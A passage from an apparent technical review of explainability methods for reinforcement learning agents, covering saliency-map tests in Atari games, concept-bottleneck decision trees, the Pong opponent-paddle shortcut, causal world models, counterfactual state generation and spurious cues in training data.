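In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Saliency maps often highlight a tunnel, which is a gap through the wall that lets the ball reach the top layers. A popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, which researchers tested by moving the whole wall sideways to see whether the highlight followed the tunnel. The highlight on the tunnel dimmed when the wall moved left and brightened when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, the researchers also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the saliency pattern still differed from the original.

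The brightness therefore depended at least partly on where the tunnel was, which counts against the premise that the agent represents tunnels as such. But the experiment measured only saliency. An agent could still aim at a tunnel that had moved even if its saliency map grew dimmer, and testing this would require tracking where the ball goes.

The test in Amidar did measure behaviour. The player in this game has to travel along every passage of a board while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player, and one possible reason was that the agent used it as a guide to a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues changed the display in four ways and followed 50 samples of each for up to 1,000 steps. They then correlated the change in reward with the change in the score's saliency, both relative to normal play:

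| Change to the displayed score | Object masking | Blurring | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | 0.149 |
| Replaced by a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed at one number from 0 to 200 for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Set to 3,000, then lowered by 1 to 20 at every step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

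All four changes altered the reward that the agent collected over time, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score stayed close to normal. The paper's main text reports the object-masking correlations as insignificant for all but one change, whereas its appendix lists very small p-values for all except the fixed score. This discrepancy matters little, because over 1,000 steps even a weak correlation can be significant. The largest correlation in the table, 0.286, means that one quantity accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in the other. Some of the correlation may also come from the analysis. After an early death, the researchers carried the last reward forward and set the saliency to zero, so both could fall below normal together.

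The maps correctly indicated that the displayed score influenced the agent, since a policy that didn't depend on it would have played the same way whatever number was shown. The premise about influence therefore holds in this case. But the agent's behaviour changed while the map of the score hardly did, so the map could not show how the agent used the score, and the premise about use remains open.

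In the last test, enemies close to the player looked more salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify and avoid nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues recorded 1,000 frames and compared each enemy's saliency with its distance from the player, then moved salient enemies closer or farther away. With object masking, the correlations after these moves were between −0.063 and 0.039, and none was significant.

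In the blurring maps from ordinary play, the correlation between distance and brightness was between −0.19 and −0.32 for all five enemies, so nearer enemies tended to be brighter, although the paper's summary reports no correlation. After the researchers moved the enemies, the values were between −0.13 and 0.13. The original association probably came mostly from something that accompanies closeness in normal play, such as the part of the board where the player and enemies meet. As with the tunnel, this experiment does not show whether the agent avoids enemies.

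These agents had no memory between steps beyond the frames they received. Atrey and colleagues expect repeated interventions to work poorly on agents with memory, because those agents can retain information from before an intervention.

### Randomising the network

Huber, Limmer and André (2022) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that this approach can't show why a claim is wrong. The map may have misrepresented the network, or the observer may have read too much into an accurate map. Telling these apart requires testing the map on its own.

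Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests for maps of image classifiers. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and drew a new map after each step. Because the weights hold everything the network has learned, a map that hardly changes cannot help anyone find a fault in the network. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. If the map looked the same for this network as for one trained on the true labels, it could not explain how the images relate to their labels.

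Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input gave mixed results. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network had been randomised, although the correlation between the maps' signed values and their original values had dropped to zero almost at once.

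Adebayo and colleagues compare the failed methods to an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model. They show that in a simple network with one image-processing layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on which neighbouring units are active. That pattern is constant across a uniform area but changes at an edge, so edges stand out even with random weights. The same effect could easily mislead someone looking at an Atari agent. Most of the screen is flat background, so an edge detector would outline the ball and both paddles, which are the objects an observer expects an agent to watch.

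Huber and colleagues applied the weight test to five perturbation methods, using agents trained on four Atari games and 1,000 scenes from each. Most of the maps depended on the weights. The most relevant exception was the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, whose maps changed comparatively little when the output layer was randomized, even though that layer turns the network's internal activity into preferences among actions. Using black instead of blur made hardly any difference, but scoring only the chosen action, instead of adding up changes over all actions, made the maps much more sensitive to the weights. This supports the criticism that led Puri and colleagues to develop SARFA.

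Huber and colleagues describe the test as a way to identify methods that do not work at all, so a map that passes may still be inaccurate. To measure accuracy, they started from a completely obscured frame and uncovered about 1.2 per cent of it at a time, beginning with the pixels the map ranked highest. If the ranking is good, the agent's output for its original action should recover quickly. They measured the forecast of reward for that action and the action's advantage, which is the forecast minus the average over all actions.

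The results depended heavily on the method used to obscure the frame. For the advantage in Ms Pacman, SARFA maps made with black masks scored 1.7 when the frame started out black, against 0.06 for random maps. When the frame started out as random noise, the same SARFA maps scored −0.74, worse than the −0.22 of random maps. SARFA maps made by blurring showed the opposite pattern, scoring 1.12 on noise and only 0.23 on black. A claim that changing certain pixels changes the output is therefore incomplete without a description of the change.

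It also matters which of the agent's outputs a map explains. In a preprint with the same title, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) add that none of the SARFA maps they looked at marked the in-game score as relevant, whereas the other methods regularly did. The score is a good indicator of how much reward an agent can expect, so it may influence the agent's reward forecast without favouring any particular action. In Amidar, changing the score did alter how the agent played, but a map highlighting the score would not have been enough to establish that.

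*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that common tests of accuracy can also rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency measures whether the named features are enough to preserve the output, and comprehensiveness measures how much the output drops without them. They give opposite results for the policy whose score is the larger of two equal numbers, the positions of a ball and its shadow. An explanation that names only the ball is fully sufficient, because the ball alone keeps the score at 10, but its comprehensiveness is zero, because removing the ball doesn't change the score.

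### Newer tests on robot policies

Recent work has moved from Atari games to vision-language-action policies, which control a robot from camera images and instructions in words. Researchers still infer reliance from gradients. *STAR* (2026), which presents a method for steering such policies, uses gradient maps to test whether the predicted action relies more strongly on the pixels of the relevant object. Its maps became more concentrated on those objects. This is evidence of how the predicted action responds to tiny changes in the image at one moment, but it does not establish what the robot would do if the object moved.

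In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) mask regions of the image to estimate their causal influence on the predicted action. They calculate the share of this influence that falls on features irrelevant to the task, and report that it predicts how policies generalise across a range of manipulation tasks. This is a rare attempt to connect a map with behaviour in other scenes. Somebody must still decide in advance which features are irrelevant. Even if the score predicts which policies generalise badly, it does not identify the change that will make a particular robot fail.

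A changed action may also have no lasting consequence, since a robot can drift to one side and then correct itself. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) partly addresses this for robots that follow spoken or written directions. It corrupts a group of inputs and adds up how far the predicted path departs from the original in position and angle. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) argues for changing the actual inputs and following the effects through later states and actions to the success or failure of the task. This comes much closer to the evidence needed for the premise about use.

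Another approach tests whether an explanation helps predict the policy. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), a language model receives a written explanation of a policy for Crafter, an open-world game, and must predict the policy's decision in a new state. The policies behave in distinct ways, so good predictions should require more than general knowledge of the game. The benchmark treats the results of editing a state and running the policy as faithful by construction, while it treats feature scores from SHAP as useful but possibly noisy.

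None of these tests establishes what the network represents. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) discusses a related problem in robots that write out their reasoning before they act. Researchers can judge from observed traces whether the reasoning matches the action, but to show that the reasoning produced the action, they have to change the reasoning and see whether the action changes too.

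### The five-part framework of Beylier and colleagues

Beylier and colleagues accept much of this criticism, and propose a procedure meant to make saliency maps more reliable. It has five parts:

1. Turn the maps into attention profiles, with a number for each object.
2. Compare agents under controlled conditions, so that a method's bias towards large or high-contrast objects largely cancels out.
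3. Connect the profiles to behaviour, because a profile alone cannot establish that the policy uses a feature.
4. Follow the profiles through training, always on the same inputs.
5. Repeat the analysis with other saliency methods.

In their study of Breakout, they trained ten agents with each of four learning algorithms. By the end of training, the DQN and QR-DQN agents, which learn forecasts of reward for each action, gave about 60 per cent of their measured attention to the bricks. The share was about 20 per cent for the A2C and PPO agents, which learn a policy and a value estimate together. When the researchers changed the bricks' colour, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their reward, while the others played about as well as before. As a control, the researchers recoloured a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks, which had no measurable effect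 on any group. The heavy emphasis on bricks in DQN and QR-DQN also appeared with gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring.

This is good evidence for the premise about influence. Because the inputs stay the same, an edge detector would give the same profile at every stage of training, so a changing profile cannot come from edges alone. The profile could still depend on some layers and not others, so randomising the layers one at a time would still be useful. Agreement among four methods makes a quirk of one method a less likely explanation, but all four could still miss the same thing, such as a cue that nobody labelled.

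The premise that the pixels stand for an object has less support, because the researchers assume it when they assign the labels. A profile assigns all the saliency inside a brick to "bricks", whether the network is responding to the brick's colour, edges or position.

The recolouring test suggests that the DQN agents did not represent bricks as a person would. A person would still recognise a brick after its colour changed, but the agents failed, so whatever they had learned about the bricks was tied to how they looked. In a custom version of Pong with two balls, by contrast, agents usually went for the ball with the larger share of attention, and swapping the balls' colours did not change their choice. These agents must have told the balls apart by something other than colour, perhaps movement. The profiles alone would not have revealed this difference.

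How well the framework supports the premise about use depends on how specific the behavioural test is. The Pong test shows which ball an agent goes for. The Breakout test shows that the DQN agents depend on the bricks' appearance, but not whether they use the bricks to aim, to time their movements or to forecast reward. The evidence linking a large brick share to fragility is also weaker than the evidence that recolouring affects the agents, because the four algorithms differ in more than their attention to bricks. A stronger test would train DQN agents to have a smaller brick share and check whether they cope with new colours.

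Each test covers only the change that the researchers made. The A2C agents coped with recoloured bricks, but they might still fail if the bricks moved. The same limit applies to the engineers' tests of the fetching robot. If the red box has 70 per cent of the attention in the robot's profile, moving the box is a sensible first test. If the robot then drives to the empty left shelf, the engineers' explanation fails despite the high percentage. If the robot follows the box, they still need to try the orange lamp.

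## Explanations that name relations, rules and alternative scenes

A heat map can show that the ball matters to a policy without showing how the policy uses it. A policy that moves its paddle towards the ball and one that moves it away can produce the same map, because blurring the ball may change the action scores equally in both, and the map squares the change, which removes its direction. Three other kinds of explanation give more detail. A decision tree sets out the rule the policy follows. A causal world model describes how quantities in a game affect one another. A generated counterfactual state is a picture of a slightly different scene in which the agent would have acted differently.

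### From objects to a decision tree

A concept bottleneck forces a model to decide from features that a person can name. One part of the model turns the input into a list of concepts, and a second part, which never receives the input itself, turns that list into a decision. Delfosse and colleagues apply the idea to game-playing agents that they call SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents. A SCoBot's policy has three steps:

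$$s_t \xrightarrow{\;\omega\;} \Omega_t \xrightarrow{\;\mu\;} \Gamma_t \xrightarrow{\;\rho\;} a_t$$

The object extractor $\omega$ turns the latest frames $s_t$ into a list of objects $\Omega_t$. The list gives each object's kind, current and previous coordinates, height, width, colour and orientation. In Pong, the objects include the ball and the two paddles.

The relation extractor $\mu$ then applies a fixed set of functions to these objects. Some compute the speed or velocity of one object, and others compute the horizontal or vertical distance between two. The result $\Gamma_t$ is a list of numbers with readable names, such as "vertical distance from player to ball".

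Finally, the action selector $\rho$ picks an action using only those numbers. A decision tree would make this step readable, but neural networks are easier to train by trial and error. Delfosse and colleagues therefore first train a small network, with two hidden layers of 64 units, on 20 million frames. They then distil it by using an algorithm called VIPER to fit a decision tree that reproduces the network's choices.

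An engineer explains an action by following the path through the tree for that moment. In a skiing game, for instance, the agent steers right because its signed horizontal distance to the left-hand flag is more than 15 pixels. Anyone with the coordinates can check the comparison and work out which distances would have led to a different action.

The relations are particularly useful to the tree because each split compares a single number with a threshold. A tree that receives only the heights of the ball and the paddle needs many splits to approximate "the ball is above the paddle". When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the trees did worse in six of nine games. The neural version did noticeably worse in only one, because a network can compute the missing relations itself.

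### What people have to supply

A SCoBot does not discover its concepts. In the main experiments, Delfosse and colleagues used an almost perfect object extractor that reads positions from the game's memory. They also simulated a worse extractor, which missed objects 5 per cent of the time and gave the rest position errors with a standard deviation of 3 pixels on each axis. Agents with neural action selectors still learned comparable policies in all but one game. The test did not cover the decision trees, which may be more sensitive because a small error can move a value across a threshold.

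A robot with a camera needs a trained detector instead, and the detector can learn spurious cues. If the detector infers a cup's position from the bowl beside it, the tree may contain a sensible rule about the cup even though the position labelled "cup" comes from the bowl.

The relations also have to be chosen by hand. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts leave out the maze in Ms Pacman, which a player needs to navigate. If a relation is missing from the list, the agent may have to use a poor substitute. But the restriction can help with diagnosis. If the engineers of the fetching robot supply the distance to the red box and the robot's own position in the room, the tree might contain the rule "drive left until the horizontal position is below 2". The rule doesn't mention the box, so the engineers would immediately know what to test.

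### The Pong shortcut

In Pong, each side moves a paddle up and down and wins a point when the other misses the ball. A game ends when one side reaches 21 points, so the final score, the agent's points minus the opponent's, lies between −21 and 21.

Greydanus and colleagues studied an agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. After watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent towards the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. Their blurring maps suggested another explanation. While the ball approached, almost nothing was salient except the agent's own paddle, and even the ball was dim. After the agent played its winning shot, the saliency centred on the ball.

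They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of actions. The ball and the opponent moved deterministically, so the agent hardly needed to look at them, and it had probably overfitted to this one opponent. This reading fits the map, but they did not test it by changing the opponent. The agent's memory, which these maps leave out, may also have held the information it needed about the ball.

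Delfosse and colleagues later trained other agents on the same game. Their maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggests a sensible strategy of following the ball and trying to send it past the opponent. But the SCoBot's tree showed that, in the state they examined, the agent based its choice on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

This led them to look at how the opponent moves, and they found that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay. They let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded both positions every ten frames. The correlation between the two heights was 0.996, so the paddle indicates the ball's height almost as well as the ball itself does. The paddle may even be the more reliable cue, because the ball flickers on the screen.

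A simple invented rule shows why this works in training. The agent moves its paddle up if the opponent's paddle is higher than its own, and down if it is lower. With the agent's paddle at height 50, the ball at 80 and the opponent's paddle at 78, the agent moves up, towards the ball. If the opponent's paddle instead stops at 20 while the ball flies to 80, the agent moves down and misses.

The researchers tested this dependence with two versions of the game. In the first, the opponent is invisible but plays as usual. In the second, the opponent is visible but, after returning the ball, stays still until the agent hits it back. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, made the second version by overwriting the game's memory. Two memory cells hold the height of the opponent's paddle, but the game immediately restores one of them, so only a change to the other affects play. Blüml,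 Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, later ran the second version with six learning algorithms.

| Agent | Original game | Opponent hidden | Opponent stationary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCoBot with all objects (Delfosse and colleagues) | 17.2 | About random level | – |
| Image-based PPO (Delfosse and colleagues) | 16.4 | About random level | – |
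| PPO (*HackAtari*) | 16.0 | – | −12.6 |
| PPO (Blüml and colleagues) | 18 | – | −15 |
| DQN (Blüml and colleagues) | 19 | – | −15 |
| M-DQN (Blüml and colleagues) | 20 | – | −16 |
| i-DQN (Blüml and colleagues) | 19 | – | −18 |
| C51 (Blüml and colleagues) | 5 | – | −13 |
| IMPALA (Blüml and colleagues) | 9 | – | 6 |

For comparison, random play scores about −20.7 in the original game and −20.1 against the stationary opponent.

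The stationary opponent provides a cleaner test than a screen with only two moving objects. An agent that has always seen three may play badly with two because the picture is unfamiliar. In the stationary version every object looks normal, and the main change is that the opponent's height no longer indicates the ball's height. A PPO agent trained on this version in *HackAtari* scored 18.1, so it is not too hard to learn.

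The scores do not show that these agents ignore the ball completely. At −12.6, the agent still wins about eight points for every 21 it loses, whereas a random player wins about one. It may use the ball to some extent, or benefit from an opponent that starts moving late. The few people who played both versions scored about the same on each (−13.7 and −12.2), so the PPO agent fell roughly to the level of human beginners.

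Delfosse and colleagues say that the hidden-opponent result calls the faithfulness of importance maps into question. That criticism seems too strong here, because the maps correctly marked the opponent's paddle as influential. They could not show that the agent used the paddle to locate the ball, so observers assumed it was following the strategy they expected.

### Why the Pong agents may differ

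Greydanus and colleagues described an agent that seemed to need neither the ball nor the opponent for most of its approach, but the agents in the later study relied heavily on the opponent. Both descriptions could be right, because the studies trained different agents in different conditions.

The earlier agent learned with A3C and carried a memory from frame to frame, whereas the image-based agents of Delfosse and colleagues learned with PPO and received stacks of four frames. Their version of the game also repeated the agent's previous action with a probability of 0.25 instead of taking the new one. An agent can't rely on a memorised series of precise movements if a quarter of them may go wrong, so it has more reason to keep checking where things are, and the opponent's paddle is convenient to check.

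IMPALA's result also shows that agents can learn different strategies for the same game. Its score against the stationary opponent was 3 points lower than in the original game, with overlapping confidence intervals. The other five algorithms lost between 18 and 37 points. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's training method may be responsible, but IMPALA also uses a different network from most of the others. Their paper describes the PPO agent's image network in two incompatible ways, so comparing IMPALA with PPO does not settle whether the training method or the network matters.

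The first agent's strategy therefore remains uncertain. Freezing or hiding the opponent would have shown whether the agent used the opponent's paddle, but would not alone have confirmed that it had memorised a series of actions.

### Removing the opponent

Because a SCoBot decides from a list of named concepts, its designers can delete an entry and retrain the agent. Delfosse and colleagues call this concept pruning. When they removed the opponent from the list of objects, the resulting agents scored 17.5 in the original game, against 17.2 with the opponent included. These agents could also play when the opponent was hidden. They didn't need to know its position because they returned steep shots that were difficult for it to catch.

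The designers could instead prune only the vertical distance between the two paddles and leave the opponent's position on the list. That might not be enough, because the action selector begins as a neural network, which could recover the distance by subtracting one paddle's height from the other's. Removing the opponent's paddle entirely prevents this, but also removes information that a good player could use to aim.

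In another repair, Delfosse and colleagues left the opponent in place and added a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball, mainly because points are rare at the start of training. A random agent needs about 2,230 steps to win one, and the extra reward reduced this to about 820. They observed that agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent either. In the same paper, they used an extra reward to correct a badly designed objective in another game, Kangaroo.

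Both repairs depend on a person judging which concepts the task needs, and that person can be wrong. In Boxing, agents with human guidance scored 69.0, compared with 97.1 for agents without it.

Distillation adds uncertainty because a tree shows exactly how it makes its own decisions, but the network it imitates may decide differently. In Pong, the ball and the opponent's paddle are nearly always at the same height, so distilling a network that follows the ball could produce a tree that splits on the opponent's position, with little loss of accuracy. The tree would then have a fault that the network did not. The image-based agents, which were unrelated to the tree, also failed, so distillation cannot be the whole explanation. But engineers who use a tree to diagnose a separate network should repeat the intervention on the network itself.

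### Causal world models

A decision tree that shows a policy using the opponent's paddle doesn't show whether the paddle affects where the ball goes. To find that out, the engineers need a model of the game. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) presents COMET, a method that tries to recover the rules by which a game updates each object. An agent that planned with the correct rules could calculate the ball's path from its position and velocity, so it wouldn't need the opponent's paddle as a clue.

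COMET first records a game being played, including both the images and the contents of the game's memory. It detects the objects in each image and then uses symbolic regression, a search for short formulas that fit the data, to link their visible properties to memory cells. For example, it might find that

$$\text{ball height} = m_i - 14,$$

where $m_i$ is the number in one memory cell. It then looks for a formula that predicts how this cell changes:

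$$m_i \leftarrow m_i + m_j$$

The new cell $m_j$ holds the ball's vertical speed, so COMET adds it to the list and searches for its update rule. It also searches for the conditions for each update. The search ends when every relevant cell has a rule. A language model then reads the formulas and gives the cells readable names, such as "vertical velocity of the ball".

Dillies and colleagues tested COMET on Pong and on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road, using about 8,000 steps of human play. In Pong, COMET correctly found the cells that store the ball's horizontal and vertical speed. They checked the variables that drive the updates by changing them directly. For instance, setting the ball's horizontal speed to zero should make it move straight up or down.

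But COMET was also wrong about the correlation it was meant to untangle, using the ball's vertical speed as the speed of the opponent's paddle. The paddle actually moves down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above it. Because the paddle follows the ball, the two speeds match at nearly every step, and the regression favours the simpler formula.

More recordings of ordinary play would probably not solve this, because the two rules give the same answer nearly all the time. Dillies and colleagues propose that COMET should change the ball's speed and check whether the paddle's movement changes directly with it. They also suggest that a language model could pick the more plausible rule. They carried out interventions by hand but had not yet built them into the method.

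COMET also needs access to the game's internal memory, which has no equivalent in a physical room. Dillies and colleagues point out that many agents learn first in simulators, where such access is possible. Their paper evaluates only the extracted models. It does not train an agent with one and test it against a stationary opponent, so the expected benefit is still a hypothesis. A causal world model also describes the game, not the policy, so engineers diagnosing an agent have to combine it with evidence about what the agent uses. If a tree relies on the opponent's height but, according to the world model, that height has no effect on an approaching ball, engineers have good reason to call the height a spurious cue.

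### Generating a counterfactual state

*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) explains why an agent chooses action $a$ in a scene $s$ by generating a counterfactual state $s'$, a minimally changed scene in which the agent chooses a different action, $a'$. In an example from Space Invaders, the agent moves left and shoots, but it moves right when one enemy is removed from the scene. This suggests that the agent chose its original action partly because of that enemy.

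To produce such pictures, they split the trained agent into two parts. The first, $A$, turns a game image into a short list of numbers $z = A(s)$, taken from a layer near the end of the network. The second, $\pi$, turns $z$ into a probability for each action. They then train an encoder $E$, which compresses the image separately, and a generator $G$, which has to redraw the image from that compressed version and the action probabilities. Over a set $X$ of scenes from the agent's own play, training reduces the average error

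$$L_{AE} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{s \in X}\left\|G\big(E(s),\pi(A(s))\big)-s\right\|_2^2.$$

This is not enough, because the generator can redraw everything from $E(s)$ without using the action probabilities, in which case changing them would not change the picture. Olson and colleagues therefore add a discriminator, a network trained to predict the action probabilities from $E(s)$, and train the encoder to make those predictions inaccurate. Ideally, $E(s)$ then keeps the parts of the scene that don't affect the action, such as the background, and loses those that do, such as a threatening alien. The generator has to reconstruct the alien from the action probabilities, so new probabilities should produce a scene with a different alien or none.

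To find suitable probabilities, the method starts from the agent's own $z$ and moves gradually in a direction that makes $a'$ more likely. But many values of $z$ do not correspond to any real scene, and pictures made from them look wrong. Olson and colleagues therefore train another pair of networks, a Wasserstein auto-encoder, that maps $z$ into a smoother space with fewer such points. They move through that space, convert the result back into action probabilities and pass these to the generator together with the original $E(s)$.

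*GANterfactual-RL* (2023), by Huber, Demmler and colleagues, uses a simpler method. It treats each action as a category of image and uses StarGAN, a network that translates pictures from one category to another. The method labels each frame of the agent's play with the action the agent chose. StarGAN then learns to turn a "move left" frame into a "move right" frame while changing as little as possible. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that this approach is model-agnostic, meaning it needs the agent's choices but not its internal layers. The generated frames changed the agent's decision more reliably than those of Olson and colleagues, and with smaller edits.

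### When generated scenes mislead

A generated picture may not lead the agent to choose the intended action, because the generator only learns what such pictures tend to look like. Engineers therefore have to show each picture to the agent and discard those that don't produce that action. Even a picture that does produce it explains only one choice. Olson and colleagues say they do not try to explain the long-term effects of following a policy.

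The picture may also show an impossible scene. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares the two generators on the same moment in Ms Pacman. The method of Olson and colleagues removes the player from the maze, while *GANterfactual-RL* moves her to safety on the left. An agent's choice in a game without a player has little bearing on how it normally plays. The second picture is more useful because it suggests that the danger near her original position influenced the agent's choice.

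A less obvious drawback of realistic pictures is that they can hide which object an agent is following. Suppose an engineer asks for the smallest change that would make the Pong agent move down instead of up. In ordinary play, the ball and the opponent's paddle are almost always at the same height, so a generator that has learned to draw realistic frames will probably lower both. The engineer sees both move and naturally assumes that the agent is following the ball. Testing this assumption requires an unusual frame in which the two are at different heights, which a generator trained for realism tends to avoid.

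The same difficulty is greater for the fetching robot. If the red box was on the left shelf in every recorded episode, the generator has never received a picture with the box on the right, and it may have no examples of the robot driving right. It then has nothing in its data to work from when asked for a scene that would send the robot to the right.

"Smallest change" is also ambiguous. Moving a small ball across the whole screen alters few pixels but looks like a large change to a person, while a slight shift in the background colour alters many pixels but looks minor. Several edits may also lead to the same new action, and showing only one can make it look like the sole reason.

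Other methods avoid some of these problems. Olson and colleagues compared their pictures with a nearest-neighbour method, which uses images from the actual game. Such a frame shows a possible situation, but it may differ from the original in many ways at once, which makes the relevant difference harder to find. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* counts only five methods that explain agents through counterfactual states, three of which use generative adversarial networks. A fourth searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present scene to the alternative one, which ensures that the agent could reach it. The fifth applies changes that the designers have defined in advance. They could use it to freeze the opponent in Pong while the ball moves, but only if they already suspect that the opponent matters.

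## Biased data and spurious cues

A spurious cue can take the place of the intended one because the training score depends only on what the policy does, and in the training scenes both cues lead to the same actions. Suppose the engineers of the fetching robot now vary the shelf, but somebody always stands a potted plant next to the red box. Let $x$ be the position of the box, with −1 for the left shelf and +1 for the right, and let $c$ be the position of the plant. A very simple policy computes

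$$\text{steering} = w_1 x + w_2 c$$

and ought to steer towards $x$. In training $c$ always equals $x$, so any two weights that add up to 1 give perfect steering. One such policy follows only the box ($w_1 = 1$) and another follows only the plant ($w_2 = 1$).

Which of these policies the robot learns depends on things that have little to do with the task. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes each weight in proportion to the size of its input. If both weights start at zero, they grow equally to 0.5. When the box is on the right and the plant on the left, their contributions cancel and the robot heads for the middle of the room. If the plant is instead three times as prominent in the image, its input is $3c$ and its weight grows three times as fast. Training then stops at 0.1 for the box and 0.3 for the plant. The plant supplies nine tenths of the steering, so the robot drives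 to the plant when the two are apart.

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result for a linear controller that takes a single step. They show that gradient descent cannot remove the part of this controller's policy that depends on irrelevant inputs, so some overfitting must occur. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, apply the point about prominence to robots. In the large dataset they studied, camera images differ far more between groups of recordings than written instructions do, which they suspect is why policies learn from the images and neglect the instructions.

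A spurious cue can even improve the training score. If the box is often half hidden and the plant never is, the plant is the more reliable cue. The opponent's paddle in Pong probably had this advantage over the flickering ball.

### Recordings and built-in regularities

In imitation learning, the bias is in the recordings the agent learns from. The people who made them chose the camera position, the layout and the order of the tasks, and the recordings also reflect the expert's habits. Engineers can search the recordings for features that always occur together, and can make more recordings.

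A reinforcement learning agent collects its own data, so spurious regularities in that data come from the environment rather than from demonstrations. Examples include a timer that always runs at the same speed and buttons that never move. More training in the same simulator will produce data with the same regularities, so removing them requires changing the simulator.

The two kinds of bias also tend to appear at different times. A reinforcement learning agent trains on the results of its own actions, and any cue that misled it during training lowered its reward, so its remaining faults usually stay hidden until the environment changes. A cloned policy does not act until it is deployed. If it relies on a cue that depended on the expert's actions, that cue can stop working immediately, even in an unchanged environment.

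Some reinforcement learning algorithms fall between these cases because they train repeatedly on a store of past experience, called a replay buffer. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the buffer explained why DQN and QR-DQN agents gave so much of their measured attention to the bricks in Breakout. They trained agents with buffers of 100 to 1,000,000 steps. The bricks' share of attention was about 60 per cent with large buffers and about 25 per cent with small ones. DQN agents with small buffers also coped better when the researchers recoloured the bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each setting had only three agents. Still, this is better evidence of a link between brick share and fragility than the comparison of four different algorithms, because the game and the algorithm stayed the same while the stored data changed.

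### A planted cue

Greydanus and colleagues planted a spurious cue to test whether their blurring maps would reveal it. They used a strong agent as the expert and added a few "hint pixels" to the top of every frame to encode the expert's most probable action. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's choices, which these agents could do by reading the hints and ignoring the game. They trained control agents the same way but gave the hint pixels random values, so these agents had to use the game itself.

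Training stopped after 3 million frames, when all the agents scored at or above human level. Greydanus and colleagues could not tell the agents with useful hints from the control agents by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly in all three games, marking the hint pixels for the agents with useful hints and parts of the game for the control agents.

The difference must come from what the agents learned, because both groups had pixels in the same place, and a method that lit up any bright spot at the edge of the screen would have lit them up for both. The experiment therefore shows that blurring can detect a cue of this kind. Greydanus and colleagues present it more modestly, as a check that the method finds regions already known to matter.

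The hint experiment is much weaker evidence about faults that nobody knows of. The hint was a nearly ideal target because it was small, always showed the expert's most likely action, and sat where no ball or alien ever goes. The researchers also knew where to look. The opponent's paddle in Pong was just as misleading for the agents, but it is a normal part of the game, and observers who saw it highlighted did not suspect a problem. A camera angle affects every pixel, so there may be no single patch for a map to highlight.

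The experiment also does not give a rate of false alarms. To estimate one, researchers would need many agents, some with different kinds of planted cues and some with none, and observers who did not know which were which. Failing to find the hint would have been more conclusive than finding it, because a method that misses such an easy cue is hardly worth using on harder ones.

The paper also reports no trial in which the trained agents played without useful hints. The maps sometimes marked both the ball and the hints, so the agents may have learned part of the game. Scrambling the hints during play would have measured how well the agents could play without relying on them.

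### Sonic and the timer

Song and colleagues found a similar cue that nobody had planted. They trained agents on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog, in which the player runs to the right, and rewarded horizontal progress. Blurring maps highlighted the timer and score display in the top left corner, along with clouds and other background objects. The game is deterministic, so a trained agent always reaches about the same place after a given number of seconds, and the timer indicates which jump comes next. The background slides backwards as the character moves forwards, so it also tracks progress.

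They followed up the map with two experiments. First they trained an agent whose only observation was the score display. It still reached a reward of 5,000, the level at which they had stopped training the normal agents. Then they covered the display with a black rectangle during training and tested these agents on 11 new levels. The mean reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with a small standard network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with a larger one. The standard deviation between training runs was 40.

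Here a map led researchers to a cue they had not been looking for. The experiments show that the display is enough to learn the training levels and that its presence during training makes agents slightly worse on new ones. Both experiments trained new agents, so they don't measure how heavily the original agents relied on the display. Altering the timer while an original agent played would have measured this. The agents' score was still low after the improvement of about 10 per cent, so the timer was probably only a small part of what they had overfitted to.

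Song and colleagues call the general problem observational overfitting: the agent overfits to properties of its observations that have no bearing on how the world underneath works. They write the observation in level $\theta$ as

$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big),$$

where $s$ is the underlying state, such as the positions of the player and the enemies. The function $f$ produces the part of the picture that has the same meaning in every level, $g_\theta$ produces the part that is peculiar to this level, and $h$ joins them. Only $g_\theta$ changes between levels. An agent that ignores it will score the same everywhere, so any drop in score on a new level must come from reliance on $g_\theta$. In a normal game, by contrast, a new level may simply be harder.

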